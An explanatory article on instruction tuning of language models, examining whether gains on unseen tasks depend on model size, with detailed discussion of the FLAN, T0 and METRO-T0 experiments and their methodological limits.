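# Model size thresholds in instruction tuning's generalization to unseen tasks

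## Instruction tuning and how generalization to unseen tasks is measured

Instruction tuning is a method of training language models, the programs behind chat assistants, to carry out tasks that a user describes in ordinary words. Nobody can write training examples for every possible request, so the method is useful only if the trained model also does well on kinds of task that were absent from its training data. Whether it does so can depend on the size of the model. At Google, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, found that instruction tuning helped models of 68 billion parameters or more on unfamiliar kinds of task and harmed models of 8 billion or fewer. (A parameter is one of the adjustable numbers that training sets, and their count is the usual measure of a model's size.)

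Instruction tuning starts with a base model, a language model trained only to predict text from a very large collection of documents. Developers call this training stage pretraining. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A base model continues the text it is given, and may or may not follow instructions in it. When Wei and colleagues gave their 137-billion-parameter base model, LaMDA-PT, the sentence "The dog runs" and asked it to translate the sentence into French, it continued in English, with the dog running after a cat.

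Instruction tuning trains a base model further on many tasks, each phrased as a natural-language instruction with its correct answer. Researchers then usually test the model zero-shot, giving it only a description of the task. In a few-shot test, the prompt also includes worked examples. Preference training instead tunes a model toward answers that people, or a model of their judgments, rate higher. According to the survey *Large Language Model Instruction Following* (Lou, Zhang and Yin, 2023), developers usually apply preference training to a model already trained to produce reference answers to instructions.

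### From a dataset item to a training pair

Researchers made most of the early tuning data by rewriting existing research datasets as instructions. Lou and colleagues divide such data into an input, an output and a template, the fixed wording that connects them.

An item from Recognizing Textual Entailment (RTE), a dataset for testing whether one sentence follows from another, shows how a dataset item becomes a training pair of input and target. The premise is a news sentence about a message from a Vatican office to church leaders, according to which the church still regards someone who has had a sex-change procedure as having their original gender. The hypothesis is "Sex-change operations become more common." The label is a code for "does not follow". In the template that Wei and colleagues wrote, the premise is followed by a question about whether one can conclude the hypothesis "based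 on the paragraph above", and then by the permitted answers, yes and no. Filling in the template's slots gives the input text, and converting the label to the word "no" gives the target.

One item can yield many pairs because each dataset has several templates. Wei and colleagues wrote ten for each dataset. Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, collected theirs from 36 contributors and asked for variety. In their example for entailment, the model must say whether the hypothesis is true if the premise is true, choosing from yes, maybe and no.

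During tuning, an algorithm adjusts the parameters so that the target becomes more probable after the input. Iyer, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *OPT-IML*, who tuned models at Meta on some 1,500 tasks, write the quantity to minimize as

L(θ) = − Σᵢ Σⱼ log p_θ(tᵢⱼ | sᵢ, tᵢ,<ⱼ)

where θ stands for the parameters, sᵢ for the input text of example i, and tᵢⱼ for the j-th token of its target. Only target tokens enter the sum, so the model gains nothing by predicting the wording of the instruction. Suppose, to invent a figure, that the model gives "no" a probability of 0.25 after the Vatican item. The item then adds −ln 0.25, or about 1.39, to the loss. At a probability of 0.9 it would add about 0.11. The formula contains no term for tasks outside the tuning data. Any improvement there is a by-product, and researchers have to measure it separately.

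Two model designs recur in this literature. Decoder-only models, such as GPT-3, LaMDA-PT and Meta's OPT, treat the input and target as a single sequence and predict each token from the tokens before it. Encoder-decoder models have an encoder that reads the whole input, so each input token can draw on both earlier and later ones, and a decoder that produces the target token by token. Google's T5 is the usual example. T5 was pretrained to restore deleted pieces of text, so Sanh and colleagues started from a version that had been trained on another 100 billion tokens of ordinary text prediction.

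### Four degrees of novelty

"Unseen" can mean three things. If the tuning data include the training set of RTE, an entailment dataset, the remaining RTE items are new examples of a known dataset, and a good score on them is ordinary supervised learning. If the tuning data omit RTE but include SNLI, another entailment dataset, RTE is a new dataset of a known task. If they omit every entailment dataset, RTE belongs to a new task cluster (a group of datasets that test the same kind of task). Iyer and colleagues built their benchmark to measure all three on the same model.

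The instruction can also be new even when the task is familiar. *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models* (2023) isolates this case by testing three families of tuned models on instructions for 75 tasks, collected from 36 graduate students in language processing. The models consistently performed worse with instructions that had not occurred in training. Because each dataset has its own templates, a test on a new cluster normally involves new wording too, so a poor score can reflect the unfamiliar task, the unfamiliar phrasing or both.

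Here, a held-in task is one included in the tuning data, and a held-out task is a test task whose kind the researchers excluded from that data. Excluding a whole cluster of tasks is a stricter test than excluding a single dataset. A model tuned on SNLI has practised judging whether one sentence follows from another, so if tuning improves its score on RTE, it may only have applied that skill to new sentence pairs. If all entailment data is excluded, an improvement on RTE has to come from what the model learned on other kinds of task, perhaps the habit of reading a question and answering in the requested form.

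Wei and colleagues count a dataset as unseen only if it meets this condition. When they test entailment, they also exclude paraphrase detection from training, because two sentences that paraphrase each other also entail each other. This approach requires a separate tuned model for every cluster they test. Sanh and colleagues tuned one main model and kept four kinds of task out of its training: entailment, word-sense disambiguation, sentence completion and coreference resolution (working out which expressions refer to the same thing). Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) define a task as unseen if the model has trained on none of its instances. By that definition alone, RTE would count as unseen after training on SNLI, but the test set in their 1,616-task collection, *Super-NaturalInstructions*, consists of 12 whole categories containing 154 tasks.

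The test's strictness depends on how well the task clusters are drawn. Sanh and colleagues call the categories fuzzy and group datasets by format more than by the skill they require. They note that "commonsense" datasets range from grade-school science to American cultural norms. Templates can also blur the boundaries. Some reverse a task, so that a question-answering dataset also trains the model to write questions, and Iyer and colleagues removed such templates to keep their categories clean. They also searched for 13-token sequences shared between training and test tasks and manually examined about 14,000 pairs of tasks with noticeable overlap.

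Tasks held out of instruction tuning are not removed from the pretraining data, so the base model may already have been trained on some form of them. For example, many websites list trivia questions with their answers, and Sanh and colleagues observe that pretraining on these pages directly trains a model for question answering.

### Two ways of scoring an answer

When a task has a fixed set of answers, researchers can use rank classification, which computes the probability the model gives each permitted answer and counts the most probable one as its choice. Suppose a base model gives "no" a probability of 0.03 after the Vatican item and "yes" a probability of 0.02 (both figures invented). It gets the item right, although it would almost certainly have produced something else if left to write freely. Wei and colleagues describe a defect in this measure. Probability spreads over all the ways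 of expressing an answer, so a model that favors "certainly" or "that's right" gives less probability to "yes". They list the permitted answers in the prompt to reduce this problem.

The alternative is to have the model generate text and then score it. Translation and summarization require this anyway. Wang and colleagues also do it for classification, because they argue that a realistic test of generalization should make no task-specific assumptions. Their metric, ROUGE-L, is based on the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the model's answer and a reference answer. It gives partial credit, some of which a model can get without doing the task. In grammar correction, for example, the right output mostly repeats the input, so copying the input scores well. Wang and colleagues therefore included copying as a baseline. Human judges can assess directly whether an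 answer satisfies the instruction, but Lou and colleagues note that they are slow and expensive and often disagree. Language models can judge more cheaply, but they are biased toward longer answers.

The two methods can give the same base model very different scores. If the model assigns the correct answer a higher probability than the other options but does not generate it, rank classification gives full credit, while free-text scoring may give none.

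### The tuning gain and the size threshold

For a model with N parameters and a tuning collection of T tasks, the tuning gain is

G(N, T) = tuned(N, T) − base(N)

Here tuned(N, T) is the tuned model's score on held-out tasks, and base(N) is its base model's score on the same tasks. We subtract base(N) because larger base models tend to score higher even without tuning, so a tuned score that rises with N is not evidence that tuning had any effect. For a given T, the size threshold is the N at which G changes from negative or zero to positive.

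On unseen tasks from the collection of Wang and colleagues, *Self-Instruct* (2022) reports that the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 rose from a ROUGE-L score of 6.8 to 49.5 after training on the collection's other tasks, a gain of 42.7 points. An 11-billion-parameter T5 went from 25.7 to 46.0, a gain of 20.3 points. Most of the difference between the gains comes from base(N), because the untuned GPT-3 hardly responded to the instructions. The two tuned scores are only 3.5 points apart, so the larger gain does not show that the larger model learned twice as much.

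A change of sign in G is also weaker evidence than it looks. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Parameters | Base score | Tuned score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 38 | 33 | −5 |
| 3 billion | 42 | 40 | −2 |
| 10 billion | 46 | 47 | +1 |
| 30 billion | 50 | 54 | +4 |
| 100 billion | 54 | 61 | +7 |

Each row has roughly three times the parameters of the row above it. The base score rises by 4 points per row and the tuned score by 7, so the gain crosses zero between 3 and 10 billion parameters, at about 7 billion by interpolation, without a jump in either score. A threshold in this sense therefore does not require any ability to appear suddenly at that size. If better data or a more lenient metric added 3 points to every tuned score, the threshold would move to about 2 billion parameters, even though both scores would grow with size exactly as before.

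Three points is a small difference in these measurements. On RTE, Wei and colleagues report 73.3% for LaMDA-PT and 78.3% for its tuned version, a gain of 5.0 points. The tuned figure is an average over templates whose scores have a standard deviation of 7.9 points, and each score has a sampling error of about 2.5 points because the test has 277 items. Averaging over many datasets reduces this noise, but it doesn't remove a bias that affects all of them in the same direction.

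The choice of prompt for the base model can introduce such a bias. Sanh and colleagues tested GPT-3 on RTE with ten prompts. The prompt used in GPT-3's original publication gave 58.8%, compared with the 63.5% reported there. The other nine gave a median of 53%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Tuned models' scores also vary with the prompt. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a difference of 45 points between the best and worst prompts for Meta's Llama-2-70B-chat.

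Sanh and colleagues gave their base and tuned models the same prompts, so the measured gain includes whatever the tuned model learned about responding to instructions. Wei and colleagues gave their base model, LaMDA-PT, prompts in GPT-3's style, which resemble ordinary text for the model to continue, because it scored near zero on most text-writing tasks when given plain instructions. Their comparison measures what tuning adds beyond careful prompting, which is a harder standard and makes a negative result more likely.

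### Size in parameters and size in compute

The N in the formula is a count of parameters, but two models with the same N can have had very different amounts of pretraining. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) spent on pretraining, takes both into account. The usual estimate is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where D is the number of tokens that the model processes in pretraining. The factor of six comes from a simple count. To make a prediction, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much as the prediction did.

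Pretraining a 10-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens thus takes about 6 × 10²² operations, and so does pretraining a 50-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens. A threshold at 20 billion parameters would separate these two models, but a compute threshold could not. The estimate is most accurate for decoder-only models, because every token passes through nearly all the parameters. In an encoder-decoder model, input tokens pass only through the encoder and target tokens only through the decoder, so the formula overstates the compute by a factor of about two if the two components are equally large.

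## The 2021 FLAN experiment: harm at 8 billion parameters, gains at 68 billion

Wei and colleagues created FLAN (Finetuned Language Net) by instruction-tuning one very large model, mainly to see whether the tuning would improve its performance on unfamiliar kinds of task. They found the size threshold in a follow-up that applied the same procedure to four smaller models.

### The models and the tuning procedure

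The five base models, all from the LaMDA-PT family, have 422 million, 2 billion, 8 billion, 68 billion and 137 billion parameters. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) tested the same family on programming problems. It describes the pretraining data as 2.97 billion documents containing 2.81 trillion tokens, drawn from web pages, dialogue and Wikipedia. About 10% of the text was in languages other than English.

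For tuning, Wei and colleagues sorted 62 public datasets into twelve clusters. The language inference cluster holds entailment datasets such as RTE, and other clusters cover translation, summarization, reading comprehension and sentiment analysis. Each dataset had ten templates, up to three of which reversed the task. When the training data included four datasets per cluster, using ten templates per dataset gave no advantage over using one.

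The datasets differed greatly in size, so the researchers took at most 30,000 examples from each. They then sampled datasets in proportion to their size, but counted none as larger than 3,000 examples, so a dataset of 30,000 came up no more often than one of 3,000. These limits kept a few huge datasets from dominating the training.

Every model trained for 30,000 steps, each of which updated the parameters once on a batch of 8,192 tokens. Tuning thus covered about 246 million tokens, less than 0.01% of the number in the pretraining data. The learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the parameters, was 3 × 10⁻⁵ throughout.

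### Results for the largest model

FLAN, with 137 billion parameters, scored higher than the larger, 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when GPT-3 was used zero-shot. On 10 of those, it also outscored GPT-3 with worked examples in the prompt. Both counts use the instruction template that did best on separate development examples, so they favor FLAN somewhat more than results from an arbitrary instruction would.

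GPT-3 also had different pretraining, so the comparison with LaMDA-PT better measures the effect of tuning. The table gives percentages for seven datasets. The tuned scores are averages over templates, and the gain is the difference between the two zero-shot scores.

| Dataset | Base, zero-shot | Base, few-shot | Tuned, zero-shot | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 21.9 | 63.3 | 66.5 | +44.6 |
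| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 41.8 | 50.6 | 77.4 | +35.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 42.0 | 49.4 | 61.7 | +19.7 |
| Natural Questions (search queries) | 3.2 | 22.1 | 18.6 | +15.4 |
| StoryCloze (choosing a story's ending) | 79.5 | 83.7 | 92.2 | +12.7 |
| ANLI R1 (language inference) | 39.6 | 39.0 | 47.7 | +8.1 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions on a passage) | 81.0 | 79.7 | 80.2 | −0.8 |

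The gains from tuning are very uneven, and worked examples in the prompt can reproduce some of them much better than others. On TriviaQA, worked examples raised the base model from 21.9% to 63.3%, nearly matching the tuned model. The base model evidently could already produce most of the answers, but not in the exact form that the metric requires, so the tuning gain there seems to come mostly from learning how to answer. Worked examples helped much less on OpenBookQA, where the tuned model remained almost 27 points ahead.

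Instruction tuning did little for tasks that amount to finishing a sentence or paragraph. On seven such tests of commonsense reasoning and coreference resolution, FLAN outscored its base model on only three. Wei and colleagues explain that these tasks are the same as pretraining, so the model needs no instruction to do them. Most of the shortfalls were tiny. The score fell from 57.0% to 56.4% on HellaSwag, which asks for the likeliest continuation of a description, and from 81.0% to 80.8% on WSC273, a test of pronoun reference. The gap was much larger on ReCoRD, which asks for the missing name in a sentence about a news story. FLAN scored 67.8%, while the base model scored 87.6% with one worked example.

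*Introducing FLAN* (Bosma and Wei, 2021), the blog post that announced the work, reports an improvement over zero-shot prompting on all of the 25 datasets except the four sentence-completion failures. On 18 of the other datasets, FLAN with its best template scored above the base model.

### Training without the instructions

Further training on dozens of datasets might improve a model even if the data contained no instructions. To check this, Wei and colleagues tuned the 137-billion-parameter model on the same kind of data with the instructions removed. In one version, the model saw only the input and the target, such as an English sentence and its French translation. In another, a label naming the task and dataset preceded the input. They then tested the models on clusters absent from the training data.

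The last row below, an addition to their results, averages the base model's published scores with GPT-3-style prompts on the same datasets.

| Training input | Test input | Language inference | Reading comprehension | Closed-book questions | Translation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Instructions | 56.2 | 77.4 | 56.6 | 30.7 | 55.2 |
| Dataset name | Dataset name | 60.2 | 64.9 | 40.8 | 21.9 | 47.0 |
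| Dataset name | Instructions | 52.8 | 63.0 | 44.8 | 25.9 | 46.6 |
| Input only | Instructions | 50.5 | 58.2 | 25.5 | 15.0 | 37.3 |
| No tuning | GPT-3-style prompt | 47.0 | 60.9 | 35.9 | 10.0 | 38.5 |

Training on bare inputs and targets left the average about where it was before tuning. Labeling each input with the dataset's name produced about half of the full gain, and replacing the name with written instructions produced the rest. FLAN's improvement therefore depended on text that identified the task, not on the training targets alone.

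One cell in the table seems to contradict this, because the model trained and tested with dataset names has the highest score on language inference. Wei and colleagues trace that score to CB, an entailment dataset with only 56 validation examples, on which the model reached 83.9%. Its average on the other four datasets is 54.3%, practically the same as FLAN's 54.2%.

The control applies only to the 137-billion-parameter model, so it does not show whether training data without instructions would have harmed an 8-billion-parameter model less or more.

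### The size comparison

For the size comparison, Wei and colleagues used a single split of the task clusters instead of tuning a new model for each cluster. They held out three clusters, containing 15 datasets, for testing: language inference, commonsense reasoning, and closed-book question answering, in which the model must answer without a supporting passage. They also excluded paraphrase detection and a reading cluster that relies on commonsense. They trained on the remaining seven clusters, which contain about 40 tasks: summarization, translation, reading comprehension, sentiment analysis, coreference resolution, turning structured data into text, and a miscellaneous group that includes conversational question answering.

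Instruction tuning improved every model by a large margin on held-in tasks. On held-out tasks, it substantially improved the 68-billion- and 137-billion-parameter models but lowered the scores of the three smaller ones.

Wei and colleagues published these results as curves without stating the scores. In a summary for the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, Rohin Shah estimated from the first version of the paper that the average gain for the two largest models was about 15 percentage points. The size is plausible, since the 137-billion-parameter model in the table above gained about 17 points over a different set of clusters.

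The small models' scores rose on the held-in tasks, so they learned from the tuning data. A failure to learn therefore cannot explain why their performance on other kinds of task got worse.

The average over held-out clusters hides considerable variation. In the main experiment, the 137-billion-parameter model gained an average of 20.7 points on closed-book questions and 9.2 points on five language inference datasets. In the commonsense cluster, it gained 12.7 points on StoryCloze but changed by less than one point on HellaSwag and on COPA, a test of cause and effect. A comparison using only commonsense tasks would therefore have shown a much smaller gain at the largest model size, and its threshold could have been at a different size.

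Wei and colleagues acknowledge that they would ideally have repeated the comparison over several splits, because the base models' zero-shot scores on reading comprehension and sentiment analysis fell as the number of parameters rose. The decline did not affect the held-out averages in this comparison, since both clusters were in the training data. GPT-3's published scores show similar declines between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters on some datasets.

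### The capacity conjecture

Wei and colleagues suggest the harm occurs because learning some 40 tasks may use up a small model's whole capacity, leaving it worse at new tasks. A larger model would also use some of its capacity on those tasks, but it would learn to follow instructions in the process and have enough left to apply that skill to new tasks. Bosma and Wei likewise write that the degradation "might be" due to a lack of parameters for performing many tasks.

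The experiment did not test this conjecture. The paper does not measure capacity, so nothing shows that the 8-billion-parameter model had run out of it or that the 68-billion-parameter model had not. The large gains on held-in tasks show that the small models learned the 40 tasks, which fits the conjecture. But the gains would fit equally well if the small models had picked up habits specific to those tasks and still had plenty of unused capacity.

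If the conjecture is right that 40 tasks are too many for an 8-billion-parameter model, training it on ten should do less damage. Wei and colleagues found that adding task clusters generally improved performance on held-out tasks, but they did not report how the number of tasks affected the models that tuning harmed.

### What the design leaves open

The experiment locates the threshold only roughly. Wei and colleagues tuned no model between 8 billion and 68 billion parameters, so the effect of tuning could have turned from harm to gain anywhere in that 8.5-fold range. The data also cannot show whether the change was abrupt. In the same model family, Austin and colleagues found no sudden improvement in writing short programs. The share of problems solved in at least one of 80 attempts grew in proportion to the logarithm of model size, from 244 million to 137 billion parameters. On 100 problems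 with corrected wording, the models of 8, 68 and 137 billion parameters solved 45%, 61% and 79%. Programming differs from the tasks in the FLAN experiment, but these results do not suggest that some general ability first appears between 8 and 68 billion parameters.

A more serious problem is that the base and tuned models received different prompts. For an entailment item from CB, the GPT-3-style prompt contains one sentence, the other sentence rewritten as a question, the phrase "true, false, or neither?" and finally the word "answer" and a colon. The FLAN prompt contains both sentences, labeled as premise and hypothesis, and a question about whether one entails the other. OpenAI's researchers had optimized the GPT-3-style prompts for GPT-3, and Wei and colleagues did not adapt them to LaMDA-PT.

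The choice of prompts affects where the threshold falls. Suppose an 8-billion-parameter base model scores 40% with the GPT-3 prompt and 33% with a plain instruction, and its tuned version scores 37% with the instruction (all three figures are invented). Tuning then lowers the score by 3 points compared with the base model using the GPT-3 prompt, but raises it by 4 points for a user who types plain instructions. The experiment does not show whether tuning would still have lowered the small models' scores if the base models had received plain instructions too.

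Another result shows that the largest model's gain is not merely a product of badly chosen prompts. Wei and colleagues used prompt tuning, which fits a prompt to each model by learning a short sequence of numerical vectors to place before the input, while the model's own parameters stay fixed. They did this for eight language-understanding tasks, making sure each time that FLAN had seen no task from the same cluster during instruction tuning. With only 32 examples for learning the prompt, LaMDA-PT averaged 63.8% and FLAN 78.1%. With the full training sets, the averages were 79.2% and 87.4%. Wei and colleagues report no similar test at 8 billion parameters, though one would have helped to separate a real loss of ability from a poor match between model and prompt.

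Wei and colleagues used a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ at every model size, which raises a further doubt because that rate may not have suited the small models. When Austin and colleagues fine-tuned the same model family on 374 programming problems, they gave this rate as the one "for the largest model", which suggests they used other rates for smaller ones. If the rate was too low for the small models, tuning probably changed them too little. That would explain a weak gain better than a loss, and it fits poorly with the large improvements on held-in tasks.

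Training for too long is a more plausible cause of harm. A small model might have improved on held-out tasks for the first few thousand steps and then declined as it adapted more closely to the training tasks. Wei and colleagues would have missed such a peak because they trained all five models for 30,000 steps and evaluated only the final version of each. An experiment by Ruiqi Zhong and colleagues, also summarized in Shah's newsletter, gives this explanation some support. They tuned a 770-million-parameter T5 on yes/no questions and tested it on datasets absent from training. The model generalized to the new datasets, but its performance fell if training went on too long.

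Wei and colleagues cite two successes with smaller models. Sanh and colleagues improved zero-shot performance by tuning an 11-billion-parameter T5. The FLAN experiment tested no models between 8 and 68 billion parameters, so this result is compatible with a threshold in that range and would place it near the lower end. The second result is harder to reconcile with a general size threshold. Swaroop Mishra and colleagues obtained gains on unseen tasks with BART, an encoder-decoder model of 140 million parameters, about a third the size of the smallest model in the FLAN comparison. However, their prompts included worked examples as well as instructions, so they did not measure zero-shot performance.

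## Smaller models that did generalize, and what was different about them

In October 2021, Sanh and colleagues reported that instruction tuning had helped a model with 3 billion parameters, well within the range where Wei and colleagues had found it harmful. The model was one of the T0 models, which had 3 billion and 11 billion parameters and came from BigScience, an open research project. The number of tasks cannot explain the opposite results, because T0 was tuned on 39 datasets and the models in Wei and colleagues' FLAN size comparison were tuned on about 40.

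### T0 at 3 billion and 11 billion parameters

Sanh and colleagues started from T5+LM, a version of T5 trained further to predict text. They tested on 11 datasets from four held-out task types and scored answers by rank classification. The table gives the median accuracy across prompts for each dataset, in percent, next to the score from guessing.

| Dataset | Guessing | Untuned, 11B | Tuned, 3B | Tuned, 11B |
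|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (entailment) | 50.0 | 51.8 | 64.1 | 81.2 |
| CB (entailment) | 33.3 | 33.9 | 50.0 | 78.6 |
| ANLI R1 (entailment) | 33.3 | 32.9 | 33.7 | 44.7 |
| ANLI R2 (entailment) | 33.3 | 32.9 | 33.4 | 39.4 |
| ANLI R3 (entailment) | 33.3 | 33.8 | 33.3 | 42.4 |
| WSC (pronoun reference) | 50.0 | 57.7 | 64.4 | 64.4 |
| Winogrande (pronoun reference) | 50.0 | 50.7 | 50.5 | 60.5 |
| COPA (cause and effect) | 50.0 | 55.0 | 74.9 | 90.8 |
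| StoryCloze (story endings) | 50.0 | 48.9 | 85.1 | 94.7 |
| HellaSwag (likeliest continuation) | 25.0 | 27.7 | 27.5 | 33.7 |
| WiC (word senses) | 50.0 | 50.2 | 50.4 | 57.2 |
| Average | 41.7 | 43.2 | 51.6 | 62.5 |

Tuning the 11-billion-parameter model raised its score on every dataset and increased its average by 19.3 points. The gain at 3 billion parameters is less certain, because Sanh and colleagues list no scores for an untuned model of that size. But the untuned 11-billion-parameter model averages only 1.5 points above guessing, and a smaller version is unlikely to do better, so the gain at 3 billion is probably between 8 and 10 points.

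Almost all of that gain comes from five datasets: RTE, CB, WSC, COPA and StoryCloze. On the other six, the tuned 3-billion-parameter model scores within a point of the untuned 11-billion-parameter one, while the tuned 11-billion-parameter model gains 6 to 12 points. A team testing only on those six would have reported a size threshold between 3 and 11 billion parameters.

The low starting point also matters. A model that already scores near chance can hardly get worse, so these tests could show a gain but not much harm. T5+LM predicts text poorly for its size. On LAMBADA, which tests prediction of the next word in a passage, it scored 6.2%, while the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored 72.5% (some of that lead probably reflects LAMBADA passages in GPT-3's training data). The same GPT-3 model scored 70.9% on HellaSwag without tuning, according to Gong, Xiong and colleagues (2023), *Model-Generated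 Pretraining Signals Improves Zero-Shot Generalization of Text-to-Text Transformers*. If T0's base model had started there, T0's 33.7% would have counted as a loss of 37 points. The instructions themselves account for part of T0's low HellaSwag score, which rose to 57.9% when Sanh and colleagues removed them from the prompts.

T0, with 11 billion parameters, matched or outscored every version of GPT-3 on 9 of the 11 datasets, all but Winogrande and HellaSwag, although the largest GPT-3 is about 16 times its size. Two of the nine, COPA and WSC, were ties, with T0 a point or less behind the largest GPT-3. On WiC, GPT-3's published score is 0%, far below guessing, which suggests a problem with the prompt or the scoring more than an inability to distinguish word senses. The other six were clear wins, five of them on entailment datasets.

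Sanh and colleagues also tested T0 on 14 tasks from BIG-bench, a benchmark of unusual skills such as solving logic puzzles and telling facts from common misconceptions. T0 outscored T5+LM on all 14, by a median of about 5 points.

### More prompts and more datasets

Sanh and colleagues suspected that the variety of their prompts had helped. One template for detecting duplicate questions, for example, is written as a request from a Quora administrator who wants to know whether he can merge two posts. To test this, they tuned the 11-billion-parameter model again with fewer prompts per dataset, keeping the datasets and the number of training steps the same. The averages below are calculated from their median scores.

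| Prompts per dataset | Average on the 11 held-out datasets |
|---|---|
| None (no tuning) | 43.2 |
| 1 | 57.3 |
| 5.7 on average | 60.0 |
| 8.0 on average (T0) | 62.5 |

One randomly chosen prompt per dataset produced a gain of 14 points, and the remaining prompts added about 5 more. Nearly half of those 5 points came from CB, a very small dataset. The prompts added in going from an average of 5.7 to 8.0 per dataset reverse or otherwise change the task, but they still improved the median on 9 of the 11 datasets.

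In FLAN, by contrast, ten templates per dataset gave no advantage over one. Sanh and colleagues think the more varied wording of their own templates could explain the difference, but they did not test this by training a model on FLAN's templates.

Sanh and colleagues also tuned two models on more datasets than T0's 39, using 49 for T0+ and 55 for T0++. The additions cover most of the original test tasks, so only the five entailment datasets remain held out for all three models. Going from 39 to 55 datasets raised the median on all five, by an average of 4.6 points. Sanh and colleagues write that T0+ also has higher medians than T0 on all five, but their table of full results shows lower medians on three. On RTE, the median falls from 81.2% for T0 to 65.0% for T0+. The table therefore doesn't support a steady improvement with each addition.

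### The same tuning applied to six base models

T0 and FLAN differ in so many ways that comparing their scores cannot isolate a cause. Members of BigScience therefore pretrained a set of new models and gave all of them T0's tuning. *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?* (Wang, Roberts and colleagues, 2022) compares three architectures: an encoder-decoder, a causal decoder (the ordinary decoder-only design), and a non-causal decoder. The non-causal decoder has the same parameters as the causal one, but its input tokens can also attend to later input tokens.

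They combined these architectures with two kinds of pretraining, text prediction and masked pretraining (restoring deleted pieces of text, as T5 does). For the non-causal decoder and the encoder-decoder, text prediction began at a random point in each text.

All six models processed 168 billion tokens of web text in pretraining and 13 billion tokens in tuning. The decoders have 4.8 billion parameters and the encoder-decoders have 11 billion, but both use about the same amount of compute. The scores are averages over T0's 11 held-out datasets, on which guessing gives 41.7%.

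| Architecture | Pretraining | Parameters | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal decoder | Text prediction | 4.8B | 42.4 | 51.4 |
| Non-causal decoder | Text prediction | 4.8B | 41.8 | 54.0 |
| Encoder-decoder | Text prediction | 11B | 41.7 | 45.8 |
| Causal decoder | Masked | 4.8B | – | 50.3 |
| Non-causal decoder | Masked | 4.8B | – | 55.2 |
| Encoder-decoder | Masked | 11B | – | 60.6 |

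Wang, Roberts and colleagues give no scores before tuning for the last three, since models with only masked pretraining are unsuited to answering prompts.

The model in the first row is the most relevant to the FLAN result because it has the same architecture and kind of pretraining as FLAN's 8-billion-parameter model. It is smaller, yet it gained 9.0 points, so instruction tuning can improve a decoder-only model of about 5 billion parameters on held-out tasks.

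As with T0, though, the base model scored close to chance before tuning, so its score had little room to fall. A second benchmark in the same study reduces this problem because its 31 datasets use prompts modeled on GPT-3's, which suit untuned decoders. On this benchmark, the untuned causal decoder scored 44.2%, well above the 32.9% for guessing, and tuning raised its score to 50.4%. With half the pretraining, the same model improved from 42.4% to 49.0%.

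This benchmark is weak in a different way, because three of its datasets were in the tuning data and several others are new datasets of a familiar kind, such as multiple-choice questions. The three alone cannot explain the 6.2-point rise in the average, since each would have to gain about 64 points, and guessing already scores 50% on two of them. But some of the improvement may come from practice on similar tasks. Neither average exactly repeats the FLAN test, which used kinds of tasks absent from the tuning data and gave the base model favorable prompts, but both suggest a gain.

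The table also shows that the effect of pretraining depends on the architecture. The encoder-decoder did best of all with masked pretraining but worst with text prediction. Its 4.1-point gain with text prediction was less than half that of the causal decoder, which has fewer than half as many parameters. The kind of pretraining made little difference for the causal decoder.

Another test in the study started every run from the same model. Wang, Roberts and colleagues took the causal decoder after its 168 billion tokens and trained it on 51 billion more. With further text prediction, it reached 52.1% after tuning. When they converted it to a non-causal decoder and used masked pretraining for the extra tokens, it reached 54.9%. Converting it only for the tuning stage had no effect (52.0%), so the 2.9-point gap between the two converted models seems to come from the masked pretraining.

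### Encoder-decoders below 1 billion parameters

Gong and colleagues changed the pretraining further and obtained good results with much smaller models. Their method, METRO, uses a small helper model to make the pretraining exercise harder. The researchers hide a few words in a sentence, and the helper fills the gaps with its own guesses. For example, "Thank you for inviting me to your party last week" might become "Thank you for giving me to your party apple week". The main model's encoder must classify each token as original or replaced, and its decoder must recover the original sentence. Afterward, the researchers discard the helper and tune the main model on T0's data to produce METRO-T0.

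METRO-T0, with 775 million parameters, averaged 58.0% on the 11 held-out datasets, compared with 51.0% for the 3-billion-parameter T0 and 60.8% for the 11-billion-parameter T0. (These averages use mean scores over prompts instead of medians, so they differ slightly from those above.) METRO-T0 beat the 3-billion-parameter T0 on every dataset except WSC, scoring 88.0% against 72.4% on COPA and 65.5% against 45.4% on CB.

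Much of the lead over the original T0 must come from changes other than METRO, such as the pretraining text, its amount, and adjustments to the architecture, although Gong and colleagues attribute the improvement to METRO. They also trained control T0 models with ordinary T5-style pretraining, keeping everything else the same. At 256 million parameters, the control averaged 51.3%, level with the original 3-billion-parameter T0, and METRO added 2.9 points. At 226 million parameters, with far less pretraining, the METRO and control models both averaged 49.4% when tuned on the same data. They list no matching control at 775 million.

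These controls matter more for the size threshold than METRO does. The 226-million-parameter control is about half the size of the smallest FLAN model, but after tuning it averaged almost 8 points above guessing. It clearly beat guessing on the same five datasets as the 3-billion-parameter T0, scoring 81.0% on StoryCloze and 70.6% on COPA, and stayed within about 3 points of guessing on the other six. Gong and colleagues do not list its untuned scores, but tuning almost certainly helped, since even the untuned 11-billion-parameter T5+LM barely exceeds guessing. Very small models can therefore do some held-out tasks after tuning, while a 3-billion-parameter model tuned with the original T0 recipe still cannot do others.

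Gong and colleagues also counted neurons that stayed inactive for at least 99.5% of the tokens in the tuning data. The model with ordinary pretraining had about twice as many of them as the METRO model. If idle neurons are unused capacity, two models with equal parameter counts can use different amounts of their capacity. This correlation does not establish that the active neurons caused the better scores.

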